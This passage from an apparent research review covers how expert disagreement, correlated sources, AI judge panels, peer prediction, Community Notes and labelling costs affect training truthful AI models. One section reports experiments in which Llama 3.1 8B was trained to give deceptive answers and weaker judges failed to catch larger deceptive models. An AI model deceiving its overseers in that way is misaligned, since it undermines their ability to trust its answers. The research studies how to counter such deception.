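In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found similar instability outside medicine. Nine experts, three of them language-technology researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals based on patents. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged. The rest moved by one point, more often up than down. The reported percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the sample may have been very small.

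Lin and colleagues also tried to make a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. Adding the expert's own written criteria to a description of their background made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. Experts may be unable to put all of their judgement into words, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on written rubrics. But the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, when their standards may have shifted, and a larger model might have made better use of the criteria.

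The model matched the experts' scores 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% of the time for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that judgements are easier to learn when the evidence for them is in the text than when they depend on outside knowledge or values.

### Sorting the disagreements

Researchers have sorted disagreements in several ways. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) distinguishes causes in the material, the task and the raters, and separates systematic differences from random ones. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist settled disagreements between two annotators and recorded whether each would affect a patient's care. In some cases the annotators actually agreed but had used different words or given different amounts of detail. Two legal experts in *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) also differed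 in how much they included. When they marked the facts that bore on the outcome of human-rights cases, one marked an average of 485 words per allegation and the other 373.

For training a model to be truthful, four causes matter most, because they call for different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One pharmacist misreads a dose | Check the evidence and correct the label |
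| Missing information | The user has not mentioned a kidney disease | Add the context, or train the model to ask |
| Open factual question | Trials of a treatment conflict | Keep the spread of opinion and report the dispute |
| Difference of value | How firmly to direct someone in distress | Choose a policy openly |

A single answer can involve several of these. In one HealthBench conversation, a breastfeeding woman taking the antidepressant sertraline asked how to feel less groggy. The criteria, which came from more than one physician, gave 7 points for suggesting that she might split or skip a dose, but deducted 10 for recommending such changes without consulting her psychiatrist. They also gave 5 points for suggesting caffeine and deducted 9 for recommending more of it during breastfeeding.

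The physicians in Hisada and colleagues' study settled the caffeine dispute by specifying an amount, since about 200–300 mg a day has little effect on breast milk. In the medication dispute, they changed the 7-point reward into a 10-point penalty, because patients who stop an antidepressant on their own risk withdrawal and relapse. Unlike the caffeine dispute, which needed only a missing fact, this one also required them to decide how much risk a patient should take without supervision.

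### Correcting errors and adding context

Averaging or majority voting can remove errors if experts make them independently, but checking the evidence is better when a question has a definite answer. One HealthBench criterion gave 10 points to an answer that "incorrectly" stated that a herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines. The statement is correct, and the Japanese reviewers fixed the criterion's wording. A vote on the original criterion would only have measured how each physician handled the mistake.

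Discussion can help experts apply a standard consistently. *FactPICO* (2024) had evaluators check plain-language summaries of medical trials. Agreement rose after the instructions were clarified, and again after the evaluators discussed their disagreements. It was also higher on 15 documents they had not discussed, so they had not just memorised the agreed answers. They may still have moved towards a shared habit rather than the truth, which is a reason to record independent labels before any discussion.

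Settled labels also change what counts as good performance. In Hisada and colleagues' study, the best AI grader scored 0.851 for agreement with labels settled by adjudication, while the two physicians scored 0.756 for agreement with each other. These scores don't show that the grader is better than a physician, because the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 against the same labels, though they had an advantage because those labels came largely from their own.

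When a question leaves out information, experts may fill it in differently, and averaging their ratings then combines answers to different questions. Suppose one doctor calls a drug safe, thinking of a healthy adult, and another calls it unsafe, thinking of a kidney patient. An average of "moderately safe" fits neither patient. It makes more sense to give the experts the missing context. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) did this with follow-up questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", raters might learn that the user has high blood pressure.

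When crowdworkers saw such details while judging the same answers, their agreement rose by 3 to 5 percentage points in three comparisons of models, though none of these gains was statistically significant. AI graders' agreement rose by 8 to 11 points. Crowdworkers preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o when neither the models nor the raters had the details, but preferred GPT-4o when both did. The crowdworkers were not experts, and experts might benefit more because they know which details matter.

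### Keeping or reporting a dispute

On an open factual question, forcing a consensus discards information. If 60% of specialists think a treatment works, a majority vote gives the same label as if all of them did. Keeping every specialist's label preserves the split in the reward model, but it may not change the language model's answers. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split makes the reward for the majority's answer only $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, higher than the reward for the minority's. But under DPO's formula with $\lambda$ set at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the majority's answer by about 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would then give the majority's answer 98% of the time.

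Ordinary reward models may not preserve disagreement among raters. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that such models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's label. In the same study, a reward model that predicts a range of scores was better at detecting disputed comparisons. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, and its model can predict several separate clusters of ratings for one answer.

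These studies used general raters, and much of the disagreement they recorded was about taste. Zhang and colleagues found differing preferences about length in 38% and 44% of the disputed comparisons in their two datasets, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. A model of the spread in ratings therefore can't show by itself whether people disagree about a fact or about formatting.

A developer can also train the model to report the dispute, for example by rewarding an answer that says specialists disagree and explains why. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a reward for matching the model's stated uncertainty to the spread of human labels. On factual questions, developers should correct errors in the labels before using such a reward. If one pharmacist in five misreads a dose, a model trained to match the spread of their answers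 will express 20% doubt about a dose that is well established. Even among careful experts, the share who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true, because they may all rely on the same few trials.

### Choosing between values

Averaging works worst when experts disagree about values. In the psychiatrists' study, a boundaries score of 4 means the answer clearly states the AI's role, and a 2 means it has no disclaimer. The average, 3, means the answer has a partial disclaimer and is still slightly too directive, which is not how either A or C described it. Adding raters would make the average more stable, but it would still be a compromise that none of them chose.

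Jafari and colleagues also doubt that adjudication would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible philosophy. This is a good argument about values, but they did not test it by asking the psychiatrists to discuss their conflicting ratings. Discussion might have shown that some of the conflict came from the wording of the scale, though it could not have determined how cautious an AI model should be.

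Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts declare their clinical approach before rating, and that developers record that approach with each rating. The developer of a crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits that service. A general chatbot isn't built for a single setting, so someone still has to choose its policy. Coyne would let representatives of the public make some of these choices. Jafari and colleagues also suggest treating strong disagreement as a signal for human review or more cautious behaviour, which a developer can do without first deciding who is right.

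### Disagreement about what to say

Experts can agree on every fact in an answer and still disagree about whether it is a good answer. A and C could both have seen whether an answer told the user that it came from an AI, but they disagreed about whether it needed to. Similarly, two physicians may agree that a symptom is occasionally a sign of cancer but disagree about whether to mention this to an anxious patient.

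Most of the criteria behind HealthBench's 22.5% disagreement rate call for a value judgement, so the rate does not estimate how often physicians disagree about medical facts. Similarly, a low ICC for empathy or boundaries does not show that psychiatrists would be unreliable judges of a drug dose. Mixing factual questions with value judgements can also distort reliability weights. The Dawid–Skene procedure would give C a low weight for holding a minority view about disclaimers, and if the developer used the same weight for everything, C's factual corrections would count for less too.

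Splitting the task, as Coyne recommends, would separate the two kinds of judgement only if the factual question is narrow enough. The psychiatrists rated correctness separately, but the scale combined clinical evidence with professional experience and common sense, and also covered how much an error would matter. Their low agreement on correctness (an ICC of 0.204) therefore doesn't establish that they disagreed about facts. Asking the same psychiatrists to mark individual statements as true or false would show how much of the disagreement was about facts.

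## Can varied sources correct expert error?

Varied sources can correct an expert error if they don't share it. In March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. According to Nogrady (2024), it did not add airborne spread to its official document on transmission until December 2021. In the meantime, official advice focused more on handwashing, cleaning surfaces and keeping a distance than on masks and ventilation. According to the revised page, quoted in Medical Brief's *Why did it take 2 years for WHO to admit that COVID*, people can catch the virus by inhaling infectious particles at short range. Soumya Swaminathan, then the WHO's chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the evidence had justified acknowledging airborne spread much earlier.

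Suppose that in mid-2020 a developer asked ten doctors to compare two answers about catching COVID-19 in a shared room. One answer says the virus is not airborne and recommends handwashing. The other says it probably is and recommends masks and open windows. If nine doctors follow the WHO and choose the first answer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward $\ln 9$ (about 2.2) higher than the second's. The model learns to deny airborne spread, and probably also to favour handwashing over ventilation, because each label covers the whole answer.

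The developer would have seen no sign of the error in the data. The doctors agreed 90% of the time, and a method that infers reliability from agreement would have given less weight to the doctor who was right. The labels would have stayed in the training set after December 2021 unless someone thought to replace them.

### What a correlated source is worth

Asking more doctors would not have helped much, because they would mostly have relied on the same guidance. Suppose $n$ equally good sources estimate a quantity, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two sources have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

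$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)\rho)}{n}$$

The average of $m$ independent sources would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent sources that the group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As $n$ grows, the equivalent number approaches $1/\rho$, so no number of such sources is worth more than two independent ones. If the correlation were 0.1, ten sources would be worth about 5.3.

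A less accurate source can therefore add more than another specialist from the same school. If a specialist's error has a variance of 1, averaging in an equally accurate specialist whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first one's lowers the variance only to 0.9. An independent source with twice the error variance lowers it to 0.67 if the developer gives it half the specialist's weight. Even an independent source whose typical error is three times the specialist's would help as much as the second specialist, if the developer gave it a suitably smaller weight.

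That result depends on the weights. In a plain average, including an independent source with more than three times the specialist's error variance makes the estimate less accurate than the specialist's alone. A source that has no information about the question can't improve the estimate at any weight. Nor does a source count as independent if it copied the specialist without disclosing it.

True/false verdicts work differently, because a lone lay rater can never outvote a more reliable specialist under the log-odds weights. The lay rater can still raise an objection that prompts someone to check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, that share is

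$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose a specialist misjudges 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The table compares a lay rater who misjudges 35% of claims, with errors independent of the specialist's, and a second specialist who misjudges 10%, with errors that have a correlation of 0.8 with the first specialist's.

| Second judge | Objects to false claims the specialist accepted | Objects to true claims the specialist accepted |
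|---|---|---|
| Independent lay rater | 65% | 35% |
| Specialist from the same school | 18% | 2% |

The lay rater exposes far more of the specialist's errors but also raises many more false alarms, and somebody has to investigate them all.

### Lay panels and professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, tested whether a panel of lay people could match professional fact-checkers. Facebook gave the researchers links to articles that were widely shared, likely to mislead, or about civic and health topics. From those with a factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, the researchers picked 207 at random. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The 1,128 lay raters, recruited online in the United States, each saw the headline and opening sentence of 20 articles, and half of the raters also saw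 the publisher's web address. Raters spent an average of 36 seconds on each article.

Everyone rated the articles on seven scales, such as how accurate and unbiased they were, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings. They then simulated panels of different sizes with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. A panel of eight lay people who were shown the publisher had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, which was not significantly lower. A panel of 22 had a correlation of 0.66, which was significantly higher. Panels that weren't shown the publisher needed 12 people to come close. Ten raters cost about $0.90 per article.

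This comparison slightly favors the panels, because the average of three fact-checkers' ratings is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings and so easier to match. If the three fact-checkers' ratings were equally spread out, a correlation of 0.66 with their average implies a correlation of about 0.57 with a single fact-checker. That is slightly below the fact-checkers' agreement with one another, but still impressive for people who had not read the articles.

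A panel of 26 raters rated an article that most fact-checkers had called true above one that they had not 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and 74% to 78% for the rest. Individual raters often misjudged headlines, so the accuracy came from averaging their ratings. Using only raters with more political knowledge, or only those who scored better on a reasoning test, did not significantly improve a panel of 26, but panels of such raters could be about half the size and do about as well.

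Some of the same researchers also concluded in a later review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023), that crowds can do this work. But the 2021 experiment judged the panels by their agreement with fact-checkers, so it could not have revealed a mistake that both groups made. A news headline also offers clues that most adults can use, such as an implausible story or a disreputable publisher, while a claim about a drug interaction offers few. Only 17 of the 207 articles in the experiment were about health.

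### Community Notes

In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short corrections to posts, with a source, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note publicly only if enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

This rule can give a different result from a majority vote. For example, if 100 raters are split into camps of 75 and 25, a note that appeals to 90% of the larger camp and 10% of the smaller has more support overall (70%) than a note that appeals to 65% of each. But only the second note has majority support in both camps. Researchers call this kind of rule a bridging algorithm because it rewards notes that bridge a divide. It should filter out errors that only one camp makes, but not errors that both camps share.

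X began admitting AI note writers in late 2025, and many of the writers are now AI, though the raters are still human. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published in June 2026, examined notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Found helpful, among notes with a final verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per note shown | 304 | 908 |

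AI systems wrote 7.4% of the notes in that period. Eight AI bots now write half of the notes, according to Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes raters' limited attention as the system's main constraint. Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict.

None of the figures in the table measures accuracy, because raters decide which notes succeed. Raters may have preferred the AI notes partly for their tone, since R Street found that they praised the notes for being neutral and direct, as well as for their sources.

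The clearest weakness of Community Notes is coverage. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on X for 93.1% of the false claims it studied about the November 2026 US midterm elections. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has replaced its US fact-checking programme with a similar system. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026), a review of Meta's notes on the midterms, adds that amateurs behave differently from professional fact-checkers.

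Part of the gap comes from the rule itself, because a camp that believes a falsehood can block the correction by not rating it helpful. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. Both people and AI systems wrote notes on it, but none passed the rating process.

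For a developer who uses such notes as training labels, a published note is useful evidence that a post is misleading, but a missing note is almost no evidence that the post is true. Treating posts without notes as true would mislabel many of the most divisive falsehoods in the training data.

### Asking for several citations

A developer can also reward a model for supporting each claim with several sources. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is four times as likely to state it if it is true than if it is false. Three independent sources raise the odds that the claim is true to 64 to one, a probability of 98.5%. If two of the sources copied the third, the odds are only four to one, a probability of 80%.

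Sources commonly copy one another, and the copying is often hard to see. *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (Lewis, 2022), a feature in *Nature*, describes the WHO's change of position, and the Medical Brief article retells that feature. A model that cited both would appear to have two sources but would have only one. In mid-2020, a hospital leaflet, a government website and a newspaper could likewise all have repeated the WHO's statement.

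AI systems may be especially prone to mistaking several reports from one source for independent evidence. DiResta built an AI note writer and found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her system has to wait for journalists, fact-checkers or aggregators to repeat what an election official has already published. Several of these articles can rely on the same official, and the system may be unable to open the original to check.

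The best reply is for raters to trace each citation to the trial, measurement or document behind it, and give credit once for each origin. For a claim about a drug's safety, a clinical trial and a national register of side effects would count as two origins, but five news reports about the trial would count as one. This takes longer than counting links, and separate origins can still have the same gap, as when two independent trials both exclude pregnant women and so cannot show whether the drug is safe during pregnancy.

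### Panels of AI evaluators

Evans and colleagues proposed pooling AI evaluators from different developers. Some direct tests of this idea now exist, and the results are mostly discouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave the same questions to nine models from seven developers. Three of the four tasks tested everyday reasoning, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The fourth task was to pick the better of two answers.

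| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single model | Expected if errors were independent | Independent votes the panel was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.2 |
| The same, with other sentences | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 |
| Which explanation is likelier? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.5 |
| Which answer is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 2.0 |

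On the first task, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula above, nine such models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the models by reliability barely helped, even when Kohli used the correct answers to set the weights. The Dawid–Skene procedure did slightly worse than a simple majority vote on the first task.

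Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The three most similar pairs all came from different developers, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were the closest at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Panels of better models may therefore be less varied.

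Kohli estimates that ten human raters would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the first three tasks. That comparison favours people, because the correct answer was the one most people had given. Kohli also chose to include many sentences that people read differently, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. However, the fourth task had fixed answers, and the panel did no better on it.

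Panels work better when each model has to solve the problem and many wrong answers are possible. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had four models from different developers answer each question once, without seeing one another's work, and took the most common answer. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this method chose a correct answer from a pool of candidates 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for taking the most common answer from repeated attempts by one model. On the GPQA science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

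The explanation is that wrong answers to an open mathematics problem scatter, while the right answer accumulates votes. Liu calculates how often this fails. If $s$ is the probability that a mistaken model gives the most tempting wrong answer, then $M$ models all agree on that answer with probability

$$s^M \times P(\text{all } M \text{ models are wrong})$$

Suppose all four models are wrong on the same 10% of questions. If $s$ is 0.5, they agree on the same wrong answer on only 0.6% of all questions. When the panel is asked whether a claim is true or false, there is only one wrong answer, so $s$ is 1 and the figure is the full 10%, which is the worst case. In Liu's tests, the panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the competition problems, but it did so on 3.0% of the GPQA questions and 14.3% of those in a broad multiple-choice test.

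Gorbett and colleagues studied that case with 15 models and pairs of opposite claims. They mostly used probes, which use a model's internal activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share depended on the models' accuracy as well as the correlation between their errors, so pairing a model with a more different but less accurate one helped little.

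Correlations between pairs of sources can also fail to show how often all the sources are wrong together. If three sources are each wrong about 10% of claims, and no two are correlated, all three might be wrong together about 1% of claims or about none. The pairwise correlations would be the same in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring directly how often every model fails. It found no question, among 130 from GPQA, that all 52 models got wrong. But a developer without an answer key would not know which model was right on a given question.

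Gorbett and colleagues also offer a check that needs no answer key. A developer asks two models about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and, separately, whether it is greater. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would with a widely shared misconception.

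### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people or models by how well their answers help to predict others' answers, without using a correct answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Their slides illustrate the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, but most people say three, as did the setter of a 1982 US college entrance exam, so a majority vote would get it wrong. Someone who knows why the answer is four can guess that others will say three, while those who say three will not expect anyone to say four. In the simplest version of the method they describe, the better of two experts is the one who can predict the other's answer but whose own answer the other cannot predict.

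People could lie about their predictions, so the full method doesn't ask for them. A separate model, the predictor, estimates the probability that one participant will give a certain answer, before and after reading another participant's answer. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is the other one, the score is

$$\ln P(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P(A_t)$$

If reading the answer raises the probability from 10% to 30%, the score is $\ln 3$, or 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the score is −0.7. The method adds up these scores over all the other participants. A developer can train a model to prefer high-scoring answers.

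Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training on peer prediction then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction worked better than having a judge with 7 billion parameters grade the answers. In a separate test, judges did worse than chance at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were 100 times larger than the predictor. A weak predictor cannot work out the answer alone, so it depends more on the participants' answers, and misleading ones harm its predictions more.

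The training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows models recovering from deception rather than gaining new knowledge. The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher.

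The theory depends on strong assumptions. The basic version requires all participants and predictors to start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate result for groups with different beliefs, provided the group is large and its members come from the same population. They also assume that participants don't collude. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two of the four participants were deceptive. The method resisted deception better with a smaller predictor. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that in classical peer prediction, honesty is only one of several stable outcomes, and uninformative answers can earn at least as high a reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that no stable outcome earns a higher reward than honesty in their version, but a group could still settle on a different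 stable outcome.

Even if every assumption holds, the method rewards participants for reporting what they believe, so it encourages honesty rather than truthfulness. A group of doctors who sincerely believed in March 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne would have earned good scores for saying so. The slides describe a related limitation, which is that someone with information unrelated to what anyone else knows gains nothing by reporting it, because it doesn't help predict the others' answers. Someone who discovers an error early could be in that position. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and varied, so that nobody can be sure of being the only one who knows, but they call this more of a heuristic than a solution.

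### False balance

Seeking varied sources can give an unsound view more influence than it deserves. If 98 of 100 specialists accept that a vaccine is safe, a panel with one supporter and one opponent makes the question look open. A model trained on that panel's labels would learn to express too much doubt about the vaccine's safety.

One reply is that developers can include a source without giving it an equal vote. Log-odds weights give zero weight to a source that does no better than chance, however different its opinions are. Another is that developers should look for sources that make different errors, rather than sources that reach opposite conclusions. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weak correlation between errors, and distinguishes it from spread among the estimates. For the vaccine, a second research group with its own patient records would be a better addition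 than a campaigner who has read the same studies and rejects them.

These replies work only if the developer can measure reliability, which is hardest when a whole field is wrong. A test graded against the official answers of early 2020 would have penalized anyone who thought COVID-19 was airborne. Questions that the field once got wrong and has since settled would make a fairer test, though there may be few of them. Community Notes has the opposite problem, because it gives each camp something close to a veto, regardless of how accurate that camp has been.

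### Who picks the sources

Whoever decides which sources count may have political aims. Evans and colleagues warned that governments or interest groups could take over the bodies that judge AI truthfulness and use them for propaganda or censorship. They also feared that an official view of the truth could unintentionally become too rigid to correct. They recommended prohibiting only egregious falsehoods, letting AI systems propose unconventional theories as long as they remain truthful, and not binding judges closely to past decisions. The last suggestion would have made it easier for a developer to drop the WHO's first statement.

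Varied sources make capture harder, but someone can still capture the system that combines them. X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes, according to DiResta, and its owner, Elon Musk, often promotes election conspiracy theories. Human raters still decide which notes appear, which limits the company's influence. But volunteers can also organise, and Indicator has reported on a pro-Conservative influence operation within Community Notes.

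Allen and colleagues' design is harder to manipulate, because the researchers assigned articles to raters at random. A group that wanted to change an article's rating would have needed many of its members to be assigned that article by chance. In a poll the researchers cite, half of Americans believed that fact-checkers are biased. Balancing the panels by party answers that charge, but only for partisan bias. The researchers warn that a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority, and a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans might still include nobody from that minority.

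## What does expert feedback cost, and how far can it be stretched?

In late 2026, recruiters advertise pay of about $20 to $400 an hour for experts to train and grade AI models. A developer can get more use from a small number of expert labels by sending experts only the doubtful items, or by training an AI grader to imitate the experts. Both methods work best on common kinds of error and are least reliable for rare, dangerous ones.

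### What experts earn

The highest advertised rates are for hard-to-find specialists. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, lists up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers.

Research papers sometimes give the rate offered to experts. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) offered experts $250 an hour through Surge AI, a data supplier, for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test of reward models that handle images. They needed people who could check answers in mathematics and 30 college subjects, including some in medicine and business.

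Rates for the same kind of work vary widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily summary, gives each platform's median advertised rate. These were the extremes on 4 December 2026:

| Kind of work | Lowest-paying platform | Highest-paying platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
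| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Work in English | $12 | $160 |

In mathematics and science, the median for jobs open to US residents was $90. Pay varies partly because platforms hire in different countries. The last row is only a rough guide to general raters' pay, because work in English probably includes some specialist jobs. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' 2023 study earned just over £13 an hour, so $20 is a reasonable assumption for lay raters today.

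Advertised rates may also overstate what people earn. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or an hour and a half of work at $90 an hour, so the average contractor either works short days or earns far less than the top rates.

### What AI developers spend

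Nobody has published a total for the industry, but Mercor's revenue gives an idea of the scale. In *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from companies that build large AI models. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it has several large competitors.

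Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, an expert who earns $250 an hour costs the developer about $375.

Some developers have moved their spending from general raters to specialists. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, had laid off about 500 of its data labellers. The company said it would cut back on generalist tutors and expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

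On 3 June 2026, the Chinese government's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in writing example answers and scoring models' outputs, as Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports. ByteDance and Alibaba already had platforms for this. ByteDance launched Xpert in 2025 and says it has recruited more than 50,000 experts, and Alibaba launched Siriser in January 2026.

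Workers on these and similar platforms told the news site Rest of World that a task can take several hours and generally pays 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74). A three-hour task would pay about $5 to $25 an hour, far below the top US rates.

### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to check whether claims in a model's answers are true. Experts charge $250 an hour, lay raters charge $20, and each rater gives four labels an hour. An expert label costs $62.50 and a lay label costs $5, so the budget buys 160 expert labels or 2,000 lay labels.

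If experts are right 90% of the time, the developer can match that accuracy by taking a majority vote of enough independent lay raters. The number needed depends on how accurate the lay raters are.

| Who judges each claim | Cost per claim | Accuracy | Claims judged for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | $62.50 | 90% | 160 |
| 17 lay raters, each right 65% of the time | $85 | 90% | 117 |
| Three lay raters, each right 80% of the time | $15 | 89.6% | 666 |

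Experts and lay raters cost about the same when lay raters are right 68% of the time, because eleven such raters, who cost $55 in total, are nearly as accurate as one expert. Experts are cheaper if lay accuracy is 65%, but at 80% lay raters cost about a quarter as much as experts. If experts charged only $90 an hour, lay raters would have to be right about 80% of the time to match them on cost.

The developer therefore needs to measure how accurate lay people are on the kind of claim in question before choosing between them and experts. Lay panels did well on the news headlines that Allen and colleagues tested, which take seconds to judge. But paying someone from outside the field to research a GPQA science question for half an hour would cost $10, and the resulting label would be little better than a guess.

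The case for experts is stronger when lay raters share the same mistakes. Suppose lay raters are right 80% of the time, but half of their errors come from misconceptions they all hold. Every lay rater is then wrong on the same 10% of claims. A panel of three is right 86.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% if their errors were independent, and it takes seven raters to get back to 89.6%. Even a very large panel can't exceed 90%. If the shared misconceptions covered 15% of claims, no panel of lay raters could match the expert.

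These sums assume that the developer wants a reliable verdict on every claim, as for a test. A reward model learns from patterns across many items, so random errors partly cancel out even when each item has only one label. By a common rule of thumb, $n$ labels that are each right with probability $p$ are worth about this many perfect ones:

$$n\,(2p-1)^2$$

The 160 expert labels are then worth about 102 perfect labels, and 2,000 lay labels at 65% accuracy are worth about 180. The lay labels are worth more in total, but only if the raters' errors are random. If the raters share a preference for confident answers, buying more labels won't correct it.

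### Sending experts only the doubtful items

A developer can ask lay raters first and pay for an expert only when they disagree. If three independent lay raters are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 52% of claims, and their unanimous verdict is right 98.5% of the time. On the other 48%, a two-to-one majority is right only 80% of the time, so the expert's verdict is a clear improvement.

| Method | Cost per claim | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy if lay raters share half their errors |
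|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | $62.50 | 90% | 90% |
| Three lay raters | $15 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Three lay raters, plus an expert if they disagree | $45 | 94.4% | 87.2% |

If errors are independent, the combined method is cheaper and more accurate than using an expert for every claim, and the $10,000 budget covers 222 claims. This advantage nearly disappears if lay raters are right only 65% of the time. They disagree so often that each claim costs about $58, and accuracy is 88.9%.

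The last column shows the main danger. When every lay rater believes the same falsehood, they agree, and the claim never reaches the expert. Fewer disagreements also lower the cost per claim to about $32, so the developer might think the method is working better.

A developer can test for this by having the expert check a random sample of the claims on which lay raters agreed. If lay errors were independent, the expert would overrule about 11 in 100, mostly because of the expert's own mistakes. That would rise to about 21 in 100 if lay raters shared half their errors. Checking 100 claims costs $6,250, which a small project could not afford.

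Developers should also consider how much harm an error would do when choosing which items to send to experts. For a claim on which lay raters split two to one, the expert reduces the chance of a wrong label from 20% to 10%. That reduction is worth $62.50 only if a wrong label would cost the developer more than $625. A wrong drug dose could easily cost more than that, but a wrong release date for a film probably would not.

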